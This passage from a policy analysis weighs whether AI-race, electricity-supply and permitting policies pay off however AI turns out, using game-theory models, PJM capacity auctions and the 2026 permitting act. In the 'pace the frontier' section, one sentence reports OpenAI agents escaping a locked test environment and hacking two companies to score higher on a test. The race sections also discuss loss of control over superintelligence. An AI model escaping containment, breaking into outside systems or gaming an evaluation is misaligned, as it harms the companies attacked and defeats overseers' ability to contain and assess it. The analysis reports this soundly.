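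Several other assumptions limit what the model can show about national policy. Each team makes a single choice, and all teams feel the same enmity. The model doesn't include time, so it can't show the effect of a policy that brings the dangerous moment forward for everyone. Teams also can't make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that better coordination could allow them. A government that took the result about information literally would withhold information from its rivals, but an agreement to slow down needs inspectors, and the model leaves out such agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

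### What a later model changed

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, replaces the teams with two states and gives each a cruder choice, to race or to pause. The model treats pausing as completely safe and gives racing a safety level of 0.85, meaning a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper bases that figure on surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on that scale. Unlike the 2013 model, this one allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing to a bitter enemy. It also includes uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence.

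Four situations are possible. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If neither fears it enough, both race. At intermediate levels of fear, both would like a joint pause but each worries that the other will cheat, so the outcome depends on trust. In the fourth, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake and keeps racing.

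Roussel and colleagues find that the pressure to race is strongest when the two states are nearly level. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, for instance because the loser also benefits from the new technology. Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, since neither side can be sure that a sprint would achieve it. For domestic policy, a lead is therefore useful but unreliable. It moves the two states away from the dangerous near-tie, but one may then pause while the other catches up.

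They concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but argue that it is growing, based on expert statements, government actions and opinion polls. The statements and polls are weak evidence of what governments believe. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

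### Does racing defeat its own aim?

The usual argument for racing is that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive military advantage, so a country should build it before its rival does. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this for the sake of argument, along with the assumption that governments understand it and care most about their own survival, and examines what would follow.

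A state that expects to be permanently at its rival's mercy has a strong reason to steal the rival's work or attack it. A state racing to build superintelligence can avoid this threat in only a few ways. Its rivals might not have realized what superintelligence means, but then there is nobody to race against. It might hide the project, but its chips, electricity use and researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might hold off because they expect to win, but then the race is so close that nobody has time to spare for safety.

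A state that got through all this would still have to control what it had built. A decisive advantage probably requires AI to improve very fast, because slow progress would give rivals time to keep up. Such fast progress would also make it hardest to develop control methods in time, and losing control of a system that could overpower any army would be terrible. Even if control held, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so an American victory could end the democracy it was meant to protect.

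Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma, each would rather cooperate as long as the other does too. In their numerical example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

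With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If that payoff were 9, a state would need to see more than an even chance. If it were 11, a state should race whatever it expected its rival to do, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. People who think the winner could control superintelligence will put that payoff high. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which racing is rational. The United States would build superintelligence if it saw a 10% risk of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China would otherwise build one, and considered the two outcomes equally bad.

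The warning about war is the more speculative part of Rendall and colleagues' argument. They expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The argument also doesn't apply to people who don't expect a decisive advantage. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) describes the contest as a marathon to spread AI through the economy, with no finish line at AGI. CSIS reaches a similar position from a foreign policy of "restraint", meaning fewer military commitments abroad, more investment at home and lighter regulation, rather than restraint in building AI. On this view, China's progress matters only if it becomes large enough to threaten American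 security. Katzke and Futerman agree up to a point, since they object to a race to superintelligence but not to the pursuit of a general technological advantage. So a government can build power plants and admit engineers without falling into the trap they describe, provided its rivals can tell that it isn't racing to superintelligence.

They think rivals could tell a superintelligence project apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful while private companies do most of the frontier work and also sell ordinary services.

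### Does a secure lead buy time for caution?

The main reply to the case against racing is that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without being overtaken. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" would let the United States use part of it for safety work at the critical moment, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Fist and colleagues make a milder argument, that extending the American lead over China gives more time to manage risks and increases American leverage. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in May 2026 that democracies already have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid wasting it. Anthropic would benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

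The 2013 model supports the reply, since a bigger lead in that model means more safety. But a lead improves safety only if whoever holds it uses the extra time for safety work, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone would. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. They also think Aschenbrenner takes too much for granted, including that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first and would then either accept American terms or lose a war with an acceptable level of harm.

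Competition at home also makes it hard to use a national lead for safety. A company that is a year ahead of China may be only a few weeks ahead of another American company, in which case the national lead gives it no time to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma. A government could use the lead only by holding all its frontier companies back together, which requires powers and expertise that it may not have. A policy that widens a lead should therefore get credit for safety only where some mechanism exists for doing this, because otherwise the policy only makes frontier AI arrive sooner.

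### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, employees of the companies, including senior executives, asked for such a mechanism in a signed statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signers see a real risk that AI which automates AI research will speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results (statement reprinted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They say society may then need to buy time, but each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down together.

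The request is modest. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the statement does not call for a stop or even a pause. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, saying that the world will need to pace AI if progress at the frontier accelerates enough. OpenAI had recent reason to worry, because a week before the statement appeared, according to Axios, it had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development".

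On September 4, state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on AI companies to work together without waiting for the federal government, arguing in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. Eight days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing outside evaluators inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators and Sam Altman promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), but neither promise limits how fast a company may develop AI.

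President Trump rejected the idea. In mid-September he declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Rendall and colleagues. On September 26 he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

Yet his government had just opened a channel for the two countries to discuss it. On September 25, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US announced a line of communication for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. Reuters reported that Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The dialogue is still far from an agreement to slow AI development. IFP, the think tank behind the list of 23 recommendations, wants the government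 to use the talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. In October, Rendall and colleagues argued for joint research on AI safety, which might succeed even if attempts at formal controls fail. Such research would also make whoever builds superintelligence first more likely to know how to control it.

### Why the test includes an agreed slowdown

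Many people think an agreed slowdown is too unlikely to plan for. Roussel and colleagues quote a warning from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". As evidence, the institute pointed out that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

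That is a good objection to one country stopping alone, and the employees' statement makes much the same point. An agreed slowdown is different because the rival slows down too. But states could cheat, so they would have to be able to check one another's AI work and tolerate being checked themselves. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, so an agreement that relied on counting chips could stop working.

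These reasons justify giving the slowdown a low probability, but not leaving it out of a test that claims to cover every case, especially when two governments have begun to talk and senior people in the industry want the option. A policy that gains in three cases and loses in a slowdown is not no-regret. If a slowdown has a 2% chance and the policy would lose 2 units in it, the expected loss is only 0.04 units, and a government may sensibly accept that. But it should then call the policy low-regret and say that it is betting against a slowdown.

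The probability of a slowdown also depends on what governments do in the meantime. Lenders whose loans are secured by data centers have a reason to oppose a slowdown, and a rival has less reason to trust one if a government advertises its AI program as a bid for dominance. Work on verification makes a slowdown more likely. An official who leaves a slowdown out of their planning because it is unlikely won't notice which policies are making it less likely.

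## Does more electricity supply pay off if the AI boom fades?

Expanding electricity supply is perhaps the most natural candidate for a no-regret policy, because almost everyone uses electricity. If AI disappoints, a power plant that a utility ordered for data centers can serve factories, electric heating and electric vehicles instead. But there has to be enough demand from those other uses, and someone has to pay for the plant until there is.

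### How much demand would be left

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and the wholesale power market for 13 states and Washington, D.C. It is a good place to test the claim because it includes Virginia, the world's largest data center market, and because PJM's prices affect the bills of about 67 million people.

In January 2026 PJM forecast that its summer peak demand would grow by 3.6% a year for a decade, according to POWER's *PJM Dials Back Near-Term Load Outlook but Maintains Steep Long-Term Growth Trajectory* (2026). Its comparable forecast in 2021 was 0.3% a year, according to Data Center Frontier's *PJM’s New Data Center Power Equation*. From a peak of about 156 gigawatts (GW), 3.6% annual growth adds roughly 66 GW in ten years, while 0.3% adds about 5 GW. (A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW.) PJM thinks that large loads, meaning very large individual customers such as data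 center campuses, could add as much as 70 GW by 2038, so they could account for nearly all of the expected growth.

The 2021 forecast is only a rough guide to a future in which the AI boom fades. Heating and transport may switch to electricity faster than PJM expected in 2021, although PJM trimmed its near-term forecast in January partly because of weaker expectations for electric vehicles. Old plants also need replacing. About 15 GW of PJM's generation has retired since 2022, according to T&D World's *PJM Board Seeks FERC Approval on Data Center Curtailments*. Even so, the region could badly regret building for 66 GW if it needs only another 5 GW and some replacements.

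Forecasts of electricity demand have been shrinking even while the boom continues. PJM now counts a data center in its near-term forecast only if the project has a service agreement or a construction commitment, and this stricter rule helped lower the forecast peak for 2028 by 4,414 MW. Michael Phillips, who writes a Maryland news site, reports that the utility company Exelon cut its own data center forecast by 11,000 MW in the summer of 2026, which is about the peak demand of Maryland. Nathan Hammer, a newsletter writer who has compiled PJM's auction records, reports that developers had cancelled or delayed another 4,017 MW by September, or 42% of the growth PJM had assumed.

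Texas has a similar problem on a larger scale. Its grid operator received requests to connect about 198 GW of large loads in the first quarter of 2026, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026). About 86 GW was under active review, which is roughly the state's current peak demand. A developer can ask several utilities for power for the same project, so these requests are a poor guide to how much to build.

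### How customers pay for data centers that don't exist yet

A grid needs enough power plants for the hottest afternoon of the year, and some of those plants run so rarely that they can't cover their costs by selling electricity. PJM therefore also pays suppliers to be available at peak times. It sets the payment in a capacity auction, which it normally holds about three years ahead.

PJM starts by forecasting peak demand and adding a reserve. Suppliers then offer capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has what it needs or reaches a price limit. Every successful supplier gets the same price, which depends on the most expensive capacity PJM accepts. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay the cost and pass it on.

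A small increase in the forecast can therefore be very expensive, because it raises the price of all the capacity, not only the extra part. PJM bought 138,318 MW in the July 2026 auction, so each additional dollar per megawatt-day cost about $50 million a year. The forecast affects the price whether or not the data centers in it exist. The table gives the results of five auctions as Hammer reports them, with the amount that PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes to data centers.

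| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | – |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.33 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (price cap) | $7.27 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (price cap) | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (price cap) | $6.3 billion |

The amounts the monitor attributes to data centers add up to $29.4 billion. That is 46% of the total charges in those four auctions, which Howland (2026) reported as $63.6 billion in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

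To get these figures, the monitor estimates what each auction would have cost with no data center load in the forecast and subtracts that from the actual cost. Most of the difference comes from data centers that have not yet been built, which accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM targets data centre demand with 6GW backstop auction*. *Watchdog* (2026), a summary by the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay these prices, gives the monitor's estimate that speculative forecasts raised capacity prices by 61%, while existing and committed data centers raised them by 4%.

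Maryland's consumer advocate says PJM accepts that data centers are a root cause of the shortage. But PJM says the auction totals overstate what customers pay, because many utilities own power plants or have contracts that protect them from the auction price. In November 2026, consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction, due on December 9. PJM's board refused, and its chair, Paula Conboy, replied that buying less capacity would make the grid less reliable and that the price cap would keep costs from rising above current levels. The advocates then asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, to delay the auction until PJM removed data centers from its forecast or FERC ruled on their complaint.

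The cap has saved money. Phillips reports that, in PJM's simulation, the July auction would have cleared at $554.72 without the cap and cost $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. But high prices are supposed to attract new supply, and the auction brought in only 525 MW of new and upgraded generation. PJM ended up 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which is meant to limit shortages to one in ten years.

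The monitor's estimate could be too high or too low. It assumes old plants would have stayed open with prices near $29, when some owners would probably have closed them. It also leaves out data centers' effect on transmission costs and on the price of the electricity itself (Utility Dive, 2026). Omitting energy prices matters because PJM's total wholesale cost per megawatt-hour rose by 50.3% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and figures from Monitoring Analytics (2026) imply that energy costs made up about 60% of the increase and capacity costs about a third. Plant retirements and stricter rules on how much capacity a plant may count also pushed capacity prices up.

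In June 2025, a typical monthly bill from PSE&G, a New Jersey utility, rose by $26.87, and state regulators called PJM's capacity auction "the main driver". Hammer found no regulator that had published how much data centers alone added to bills. An AI bust would not quickly lower capacity prices, because the auctions already held fix them until the end of May 2029.

### When a data center lowers everyone else's bill

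A new large customer can also make electricity cheaper for other customers. Much of a utility's spending goes on wires and plants that cost the same however much people use them, and a new customer pays part of that cost. ESIG's *Impacts of Large Loads on Electricity Rates*, a primer from a nonprofit group of grid specialists, explains that other customers' rates tend to fall if the new customer brings in more revenue than it costs to serve, and tend to rise otherwise.

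The consulting firm Brattle and ESIG modeled how a 500 MW customer joining a utility with 3 GW of demand would affect other customers' rates. Across dozens of scenarios in four American power markets, the effect ranged from a cut of about 6% to an increase of about 9%, according to Volts' *The truth about data centers and electricity prices*.

The numbers in the following example are invented to produce roughly the same range. The utility starts with annual costs of $3 billion. Serving the new customer adds $300 million a year in fuel and other running costs. If the utility needs a new plant, that adds another $270 million a year.

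| Situation (invented) | Annual cost | Demand that pays | Cost per MW | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $3.00 billion | 3,000 MW | $1.00 million | – |
| Customer arrives, grid has room | $3.30 billion | 3,500 MW | $0.94 million | −6% |
| Customer arrives, utility builds a plant | $3.57 billion | 3,500 MW | $1.02 million | +2% |
| Utility builds a plant, customer never arrives | $3.27 billion | 3,000 MW | $1.09 million | +9% |

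Spare capacity determines whether a new large customer saves the other customers money or costs them a little. Most of the damage comes from building for a customer who never arrives, which an investment bust would cause. Governments control the third factor, the rules on what large customers pay. If the missing customer had signed a contract to pay the $270 million anyway, the other customers would be no better or worse off than before.

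Studies of data centers' past effects on other customers' electricity prices mostly find them to be small. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by another consulting firm, found no evidence that data centers had systematically shifted costs to other customers, but warned that the risk remains. Hammer cites an MIT working paper that found data centers had raised average residential prices by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, and a study from the Institute for Energy Research that found no statistically significant effect. The MIT figures are weak evidence of how the next 50 GW would affect prices, because they stop before higher capacity prices reached PJM's customers in 2025, when the region was running out of spare capacity.

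### Can contracts protect other customers?

Several states have tried to make large customers carry the risk. Since July 2025, new data centers above 25 MW in AEP Ohio's area have had to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, whether they use it or not, for up to 12 years. An Oklahoma law that took effect in July 2026 requires new facilities that add 75 MW or more to sign agreements of at least ten years and provide collateral. Oregon created a separate class for large customers, and in July 2026 its regulators raised data center rates by 29.7% and cut residential rates by 1.3%.

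E3's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026) estimates that the protections in GS-5, a Virginia tariff for large customers, would cut the unrecovered cost by about 86% if the expected demand never came. E3 prepared the paper for CloudHQ, a data center company with an interest in showing that existing protections are enough.

A gas plant usually runs for thirty years or more, so a 12-year contract covers less than half of its life. Georgia's protection is even shorter. In December 2025, its regulators approved 9,985 MW of new generation, about 80% of it for expected data centers. The utility, Georgia Power, agreed to cover the cost if the contracts fall through, but only until 2031. If the AI boom ended in 2032, that commitment would have expired while the plants were still nearly new.

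Minimum payments also help only if the company can make them. A large technology company with other businesses could keep paying through a bust, but a developer that borrowed to build a single campus might go bankrupt in the downturn the contract is meant to cover. Collateral reduces this risk if the utility requires enough of it.

The third gap is that a state can set terms only for data centers within its borders, while PJM's capacity price applies across the region. Maryland's consumer advocate complains that hardly any of the data centers behind the higher prices are in Maryland. Strict rules in Maryland can't do much about an optimistic forecast in Virginia. This is one reason Congress has been arguing over a national charging rule as part of its 2026 permitting bill.

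### A guarantee of up to $20.8 billion

PJM has proposed a more direct way to get new plants. In a one-time purchase called the Reliability Backstop Procurement, it would promise new suppliers a fixed capacity price for up to 15 years. It set out to buy the 6,831 MW that the July auction fell short by, at an average price of no more than $555 per megawatt-day. At that price, the full amount would cost $1.38 billion a year, or about $20.8 billion over 15 years.

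That is the most the guarantee could be worth, and the final figure may be much smaller. In September FERC accepted the price ceiling and the contract length but suspended the plan for five months, mainly over who should pay, according to National Law Review's *FERC Suspends PJM’s Reliability Backstop Auction*. PJM's amended plan of October 29 keeps the $555 ceiling, but PJM will recalculate the 6,831 MW with newer information, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026). Howland (2026) reported in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that, after utilities lowered their forecasts, the investment bank Jefferies estimated PJM might need only 630 MW, over 90% less. At the ceiling price, that would cost about $1.9 billion over 15 years. Making a 15-year commitment is risky when estimates of the need can change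 this much within months.

The contracts also end with the 2042/43 delivery year no matter when a plant opens, according to the PJM board's July decision, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). A plant that starts in 2032 would get 11 years of payments instead of 15.

The suppliers would earn part of this money in PJM's ordinary auctions. Under the July terms, customers would pay only the difference between the guaranteed price and the auction price, an arrangement known as a contract for differences. This top-up would grow if the AI boom faded and auction prices fell. Suppose PJM bought the full 6,831 MW at $555 per megawatt-day. If the ordinary auction cleared at $325, the top-up would be $230 per megawatt-day, or $0.57 billion for the year. If the price fell back to $28.92, the top-up would be about $526, or $1.31 billion.

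The guarantee therefore costs the most when the region needs it least. A bust would still lower electricity bills overall. With capacity at $28.92 per MW-day, the 138,318 MW that PJM bought in July would cost about $1.5 billion a year, compared with $16.4 billion. The backstop would nearly double that smaller bill, for plants that supply about 5% of the capacity.

Under the July plan, households could have had to pay if the data centers didn't come. PJM would have divided the cost among local areas according to forecast demand growth and kept those shares fixed for the whole term. Each area's utility would then have assigned its share to customers. If the utility assigned nothing, PJM would have charged everyone in the area, including households. Maryland's consumer advocate calculated that this could cost a household in one part of the state up to $10.63 a month, assuming the price reached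 the maximum and only residential customers paid.

The October version is better because it bases the shares on growth in large loads that utilities report as firm. But those reports are still forecasts for 2028/29, and a company that has signed a firm agreement can go bankrupt. PJM would charge suppliers for finishing late, but they would not bear the risk that nobody needs the plant. A government that wanted this policy to be close to no-regret would have to put that risk on the data center companies before anyone ordered a turbine.

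### Getting more out of the existing grid

A grid that can meet demand on the hottest afternoon has spare capacity on most other days. A data center that agrees to use less power for a few hours a year can therefore connect without a new power plant. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take about 76 GW of new load if that load cut its yearly electricity use by an average of 0.25%, equivalent to shutting down completely for about 22 hours.

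Brattle's *The Untapped Grid* (2026) estimates that using the existing grid 10% more could lower rates for all customers by 3.4% and connect new loads several years sooner. Using the grid more pays off whatever the pace of AI, because it is quick enough to matter if powerful AI arrives early and leaves very little to pay for if the boom fades.

Data center owners may not like switching off expensive chips, because they earn nothing from them while they are off. They can cut their demand on the grid in other ways, by using batteries, moving work to another site or paying somebody else to use less. Google, for example, is paying Voltus to coordinate up to 100 MW of small resources in local homes and businesses within PJM. The shortfall in the July auction was 68 times that amount.

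PJM tried to make flexibility the default for large new customers. Under its proposal, new customers of 50 MW or more that didn't bring enough capacity of their own could still connect, but from June 2027 PJM would order them to use less power before it took other emergency measures, according to Mondaq's *PJM Board Directs FERC Filing On Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026). FERC rejected most of the package in October, though PJM may file a revised version. A rule like this would reduce the cost of a wrong forecast, because PJM wouldn't need to buy capacity years ahead for customers who had agreed to do without it.

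### Power plants may come too late, and their emissions count

If very powerful AI arrives within three years, most new supply will come online after it. PJM would accept backstop projects that start as late as June 2032, although it would choose the earliest first. Large gas turbines have waiting lists of several years. Transmission lines also run late. The developers of Valley Link, a line through West Virginia and Maryland, disclosed in November that it would open two years late and that its cost had risen by 73%, or more than $2 billion. Nuclear plants have taken even longer. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia started up in 2023 and 2024, about seven years behind schedule.

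A plant finished after powerful AI arrives may still supply the industry that follows, so these projects can still have value despite their long lead times. But the lead times do weaken the argument that a government should subsidize reactors to win a race that could be over by 2030.

The payoff also depends on emissions. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so one gigawatt running around the clock emits about 3.5 million tons a year. After a bust, a surplus gas plant might replace an old coal plant, which would lower emissions, or discourage new wind and solar, which would raise them. Batteries avoid most of this problem, and Energy-Storage.news, a trade publication, expects them to have an advantage in PJM's procurement. They only store electricity, though, so they help meet peak demand but do little for a data center that needs more power all day.

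### Does a shortage of power hold AI back?

Some evidence suggests that AI developers are short of electricity. AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data center connections in central Ohio in March 2023 and didn't resume until regulators approved its new tariff in July 2025. By then it had received requests for more than 30 GW. In its June proposal paper, *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), PJM projects that its shortfall could reach 50 to 60 GW within a decade.

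The price of power is a minor obstacle. At PJM's wholesale cost of $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, a data center using a full gigawatt all year would pay about $1 billion for electricity. Industry estimates put the cost of building such a site and filling it with AI chips at tens of billions. A developer would willingly pay double for electricity to open a year earlier.

Developers can also build elsewhere. In April 2026 the Oklahoma utility OG&E agreed to supply three Google data centers whose demand could reach 1 GW within five years, with Google paying for the grid connections and its share of new generation. The shortage seems to affect where and when companies build more than whether they build. It is much harder to judge how much sooner the next frontier model would arrive if power were plentiful. The cancelled projects in PJM's forecast aren't clear evidence either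 way, since a developer may cancel because it can't get power or because it no longer wants it.

"More electricity" covers two policies. The first is general investment in the grid, such as relieving congested lines, replacing old equipment and making better use of existing plants. This corrects a market failure, because a new line benefits many utilities and no single one has enough reason to pay for it. Other customers would also use the improved grid if AI demand fell short. The second policy is to reserve new supply for AI. The buyers are some of the richest companies in the world, and they can contract with power plants themselves. Public support would mostly insure them against errors in their own forecasts.

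The two policies also differ in their effect on racing. A dedicated plant for a training site directly relieves a shortage that may be slowing frontier development, and a rival can easily see what it is for. General investment has a weaker effect and looks less threatening, but it can still add to racing where data centers are already waiting to connect, because they may take most of any new supply. A government that wants the power for factories and heating would need rules about who connects first.

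An agreed slowdown would leave some of the dedicated supply unused, although data centers would still need power to run existing models. Contracts could make the data center company pay for the plant while letting the utility sell the unused power to other customers. This would reduce the loss and give plant owners less reason to oppose a slowdown. It works well for a plant on the public grid, but not for a private plant connected only to the data center beside it.

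## How much does faster permitting speed up, and what does it give up?

By approving power lines, factories and data centers sooner, a government can speed them up without paying for them. If AI spending then collapses, companies stop applying for permits and the treasury has lost very little. Supporters can also point to a specific problem that faster permitting corrects, the government's own slowness. The policy therefore looks like one of the cheapest no-regret options for the government. But when officials review projects less, much of the harm falls on people who live near a project or hold its site sacred, whatever the pace of AI.

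The United States made this trade on a large scale on December 3, 2026, when President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). It is the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*.

### How a federal environmental review works

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of what they do. That includes approving or funding somebody else's project, so a private power line needs a review if it crosses federal land. A data center on private land often needs no federal approval, in which case NEPA doesn't apply.

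The agency first decides how closely to review a project. Kinds of project that normally do little harm get a categorical exclusion, so the agency writes no study. If the effects are uncertain, it writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study that ends in either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to prepare an environmental impact statement. A project likely to have significant effects also needs an impact statement. To prepare one, the agency announces the review, compares the project with alternatives, takes public comments on a draft, and publishes a final version followed by its decision.

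Opponents can then sue. NEPA doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful option, so opponents have to show that the study was inadequate, not that the project is bad. A court that agreed could void the approval, and the developer had to wait while the agency repaired its study. Agencies responded by writing longer studies.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2014 that about 95% of reviews were exclusions and fewer than 1% were full statements. Most of the argument is about the full statements, which cover many of the largest projects.

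Before Congress acted, the Supreme Court had made these lawsuits harder to win. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of Utah. A lower court had voided the railway's approval because the agency hadn't properly studied the extra drilling and refining it would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling, holding that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects and that judges should defer to agencies about what a study covers.

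### What Congress changed

The House had passed a narrower bill, the SPEED Act, in December 2025, which dealt mainly with NEPA. The Senate's version added provisions on power lines, water, wildlife, historic sites and data centers' electricity costs, and passed by 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026. The House approved it by 249 to 176 on December 1 and sent it straight to Trump, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. Accounts of the Senate's text should therefore also describe the law. The table draws on one such account, *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026), by the law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson.

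| Step | Before | Under the 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental assessment | One year | One year |
| Environmental impact statement | Two years | Two years |
| Agency's decision after a full statement | No general deadline | 45 days |
| Other federal permits after that statement | No general deadline | 90 or 120 days |
| Formal consultation on endangered species | 90 days | 60 days |
| Time to sue over most reviews | Six years | 150 days |
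| If a court finds a NEPA error | It can void the approval or halt the project | It sends the approval back for correction within 180 days, and work continues |

The first two rows are the same because Congress had already set those limits in 2023. Developers can now ask a court to enforce the deadlines, but a court can't give an agency the biologists and engineers it lacks. Some critics of the act would have preferred that agencies hire more permit staff, especially after the Trump administration's cuts to the federal workforce.

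Approval within a few months is realistic only for projects that get an exclusion or a quick assessment. Townhall's *Trump Signs Major Anti-Red Tape Legislation Into Law* (2026) quotes Trump as saying the act would cut approvals for major projects "from more than 10 years to just a few months", but the deadlines for a project that needs a full statement add up to 970 days, or about two years and eight months, if each step follows the one before. In the September version of the bill, which National Law Review describes, an agency had 60 days to check that an application was complete and another 60 to choose the level of review. The rest of the total is two years for the statement and 120 days for the last permits.

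The 150-day limit on lawsuits is less drastic than it looks, because opponents usually sue early to get a court to stop construction before it starts. Even Bookbinder (2026), who calls the act a threat to democracy in the memo *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, accepts that 150 days is enough for anyone who took part in the review. The old six-year window mostly worried lenders, who couldn't be sure that an approval was safe. The shorter limit removes that worry with little harm to serious opponents, so it comes close to no-regret.

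The limit on what courts can do matters much more. Even if an opponent wins a NEPA case, the developer can now finish the project while the agency corrects its paperwork. Only people who can show direct harm and who raised the problem earlier in detailed comments can bring such a case. That favors organizations with lawyers over neighbors who find out late. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects opponents to turn to the Endangered Species Act and the law on federal land, where courts keep more power to stop a project. Some of the litigation may therefore move to other laws rather than disappear.

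### How much delay does federal review cause?

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality found in 2020 that full environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, with a median of three and a half. Those figures predate the 2023 time limits, so they overstate how much time the new act can save. They also don't show how long projects would have waited without a review, since developers spend some of the same years buying land, finding customers and raising money.

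Lawsuits over large projects are common. Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson of Stanford University studied 355 big energy and transport projects with environmental impact statements from the same period. Opponents sued over nearly two-thirds of the solar projects, half of the pipelines and a little under a third of the transmission lines. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favors permitting reform, found in 2024 that agencies won about 80% of the NEPA appeals that courts decided between 2013 and 2022. The average case took 4.2 years from approval to appeal ruling.

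Developers can cite that 80% as evidence that four in five of these cases delayed or threatened a project whose review was sound, while opponents can reply that agencies broke the law in one case in five, and that the appeals come from a select group of bitterly fought projects. Not all of the 4.2 years was delay. Courts rarely stopped construction on NEPA grounds alone, so many developers could build during the case if their lenders were willing.

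Other waits can be just as long. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that power projects completed in 2023 typically took nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation. Large transformers can take two years or more to arrive, and the wait for gas turbines is longer. How soon a data center gets power will depend largely on the rules for connecting large customers, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). Six regional grid operators proposed new connection rules in 2026, and the proposals differ on who pays and whether a customer must bring its own power supply.

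These waits partly overlap, which limits what faster permitting can achieve. Suppose a gas plant needs three years for its permits, four for its turbine and five for its grid connection. If the developer starts all three at once, the plant opens in year five even if the permits take only two years. But if the developer won't order the turbine until the permits arrive, cutting the permits to two years lets the plant open a year earlier. The second situation is common because lenders often insist on permits first, but nobody has a good estimate of how common it is for the projects AI companies need.

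### A power line and a data center campus

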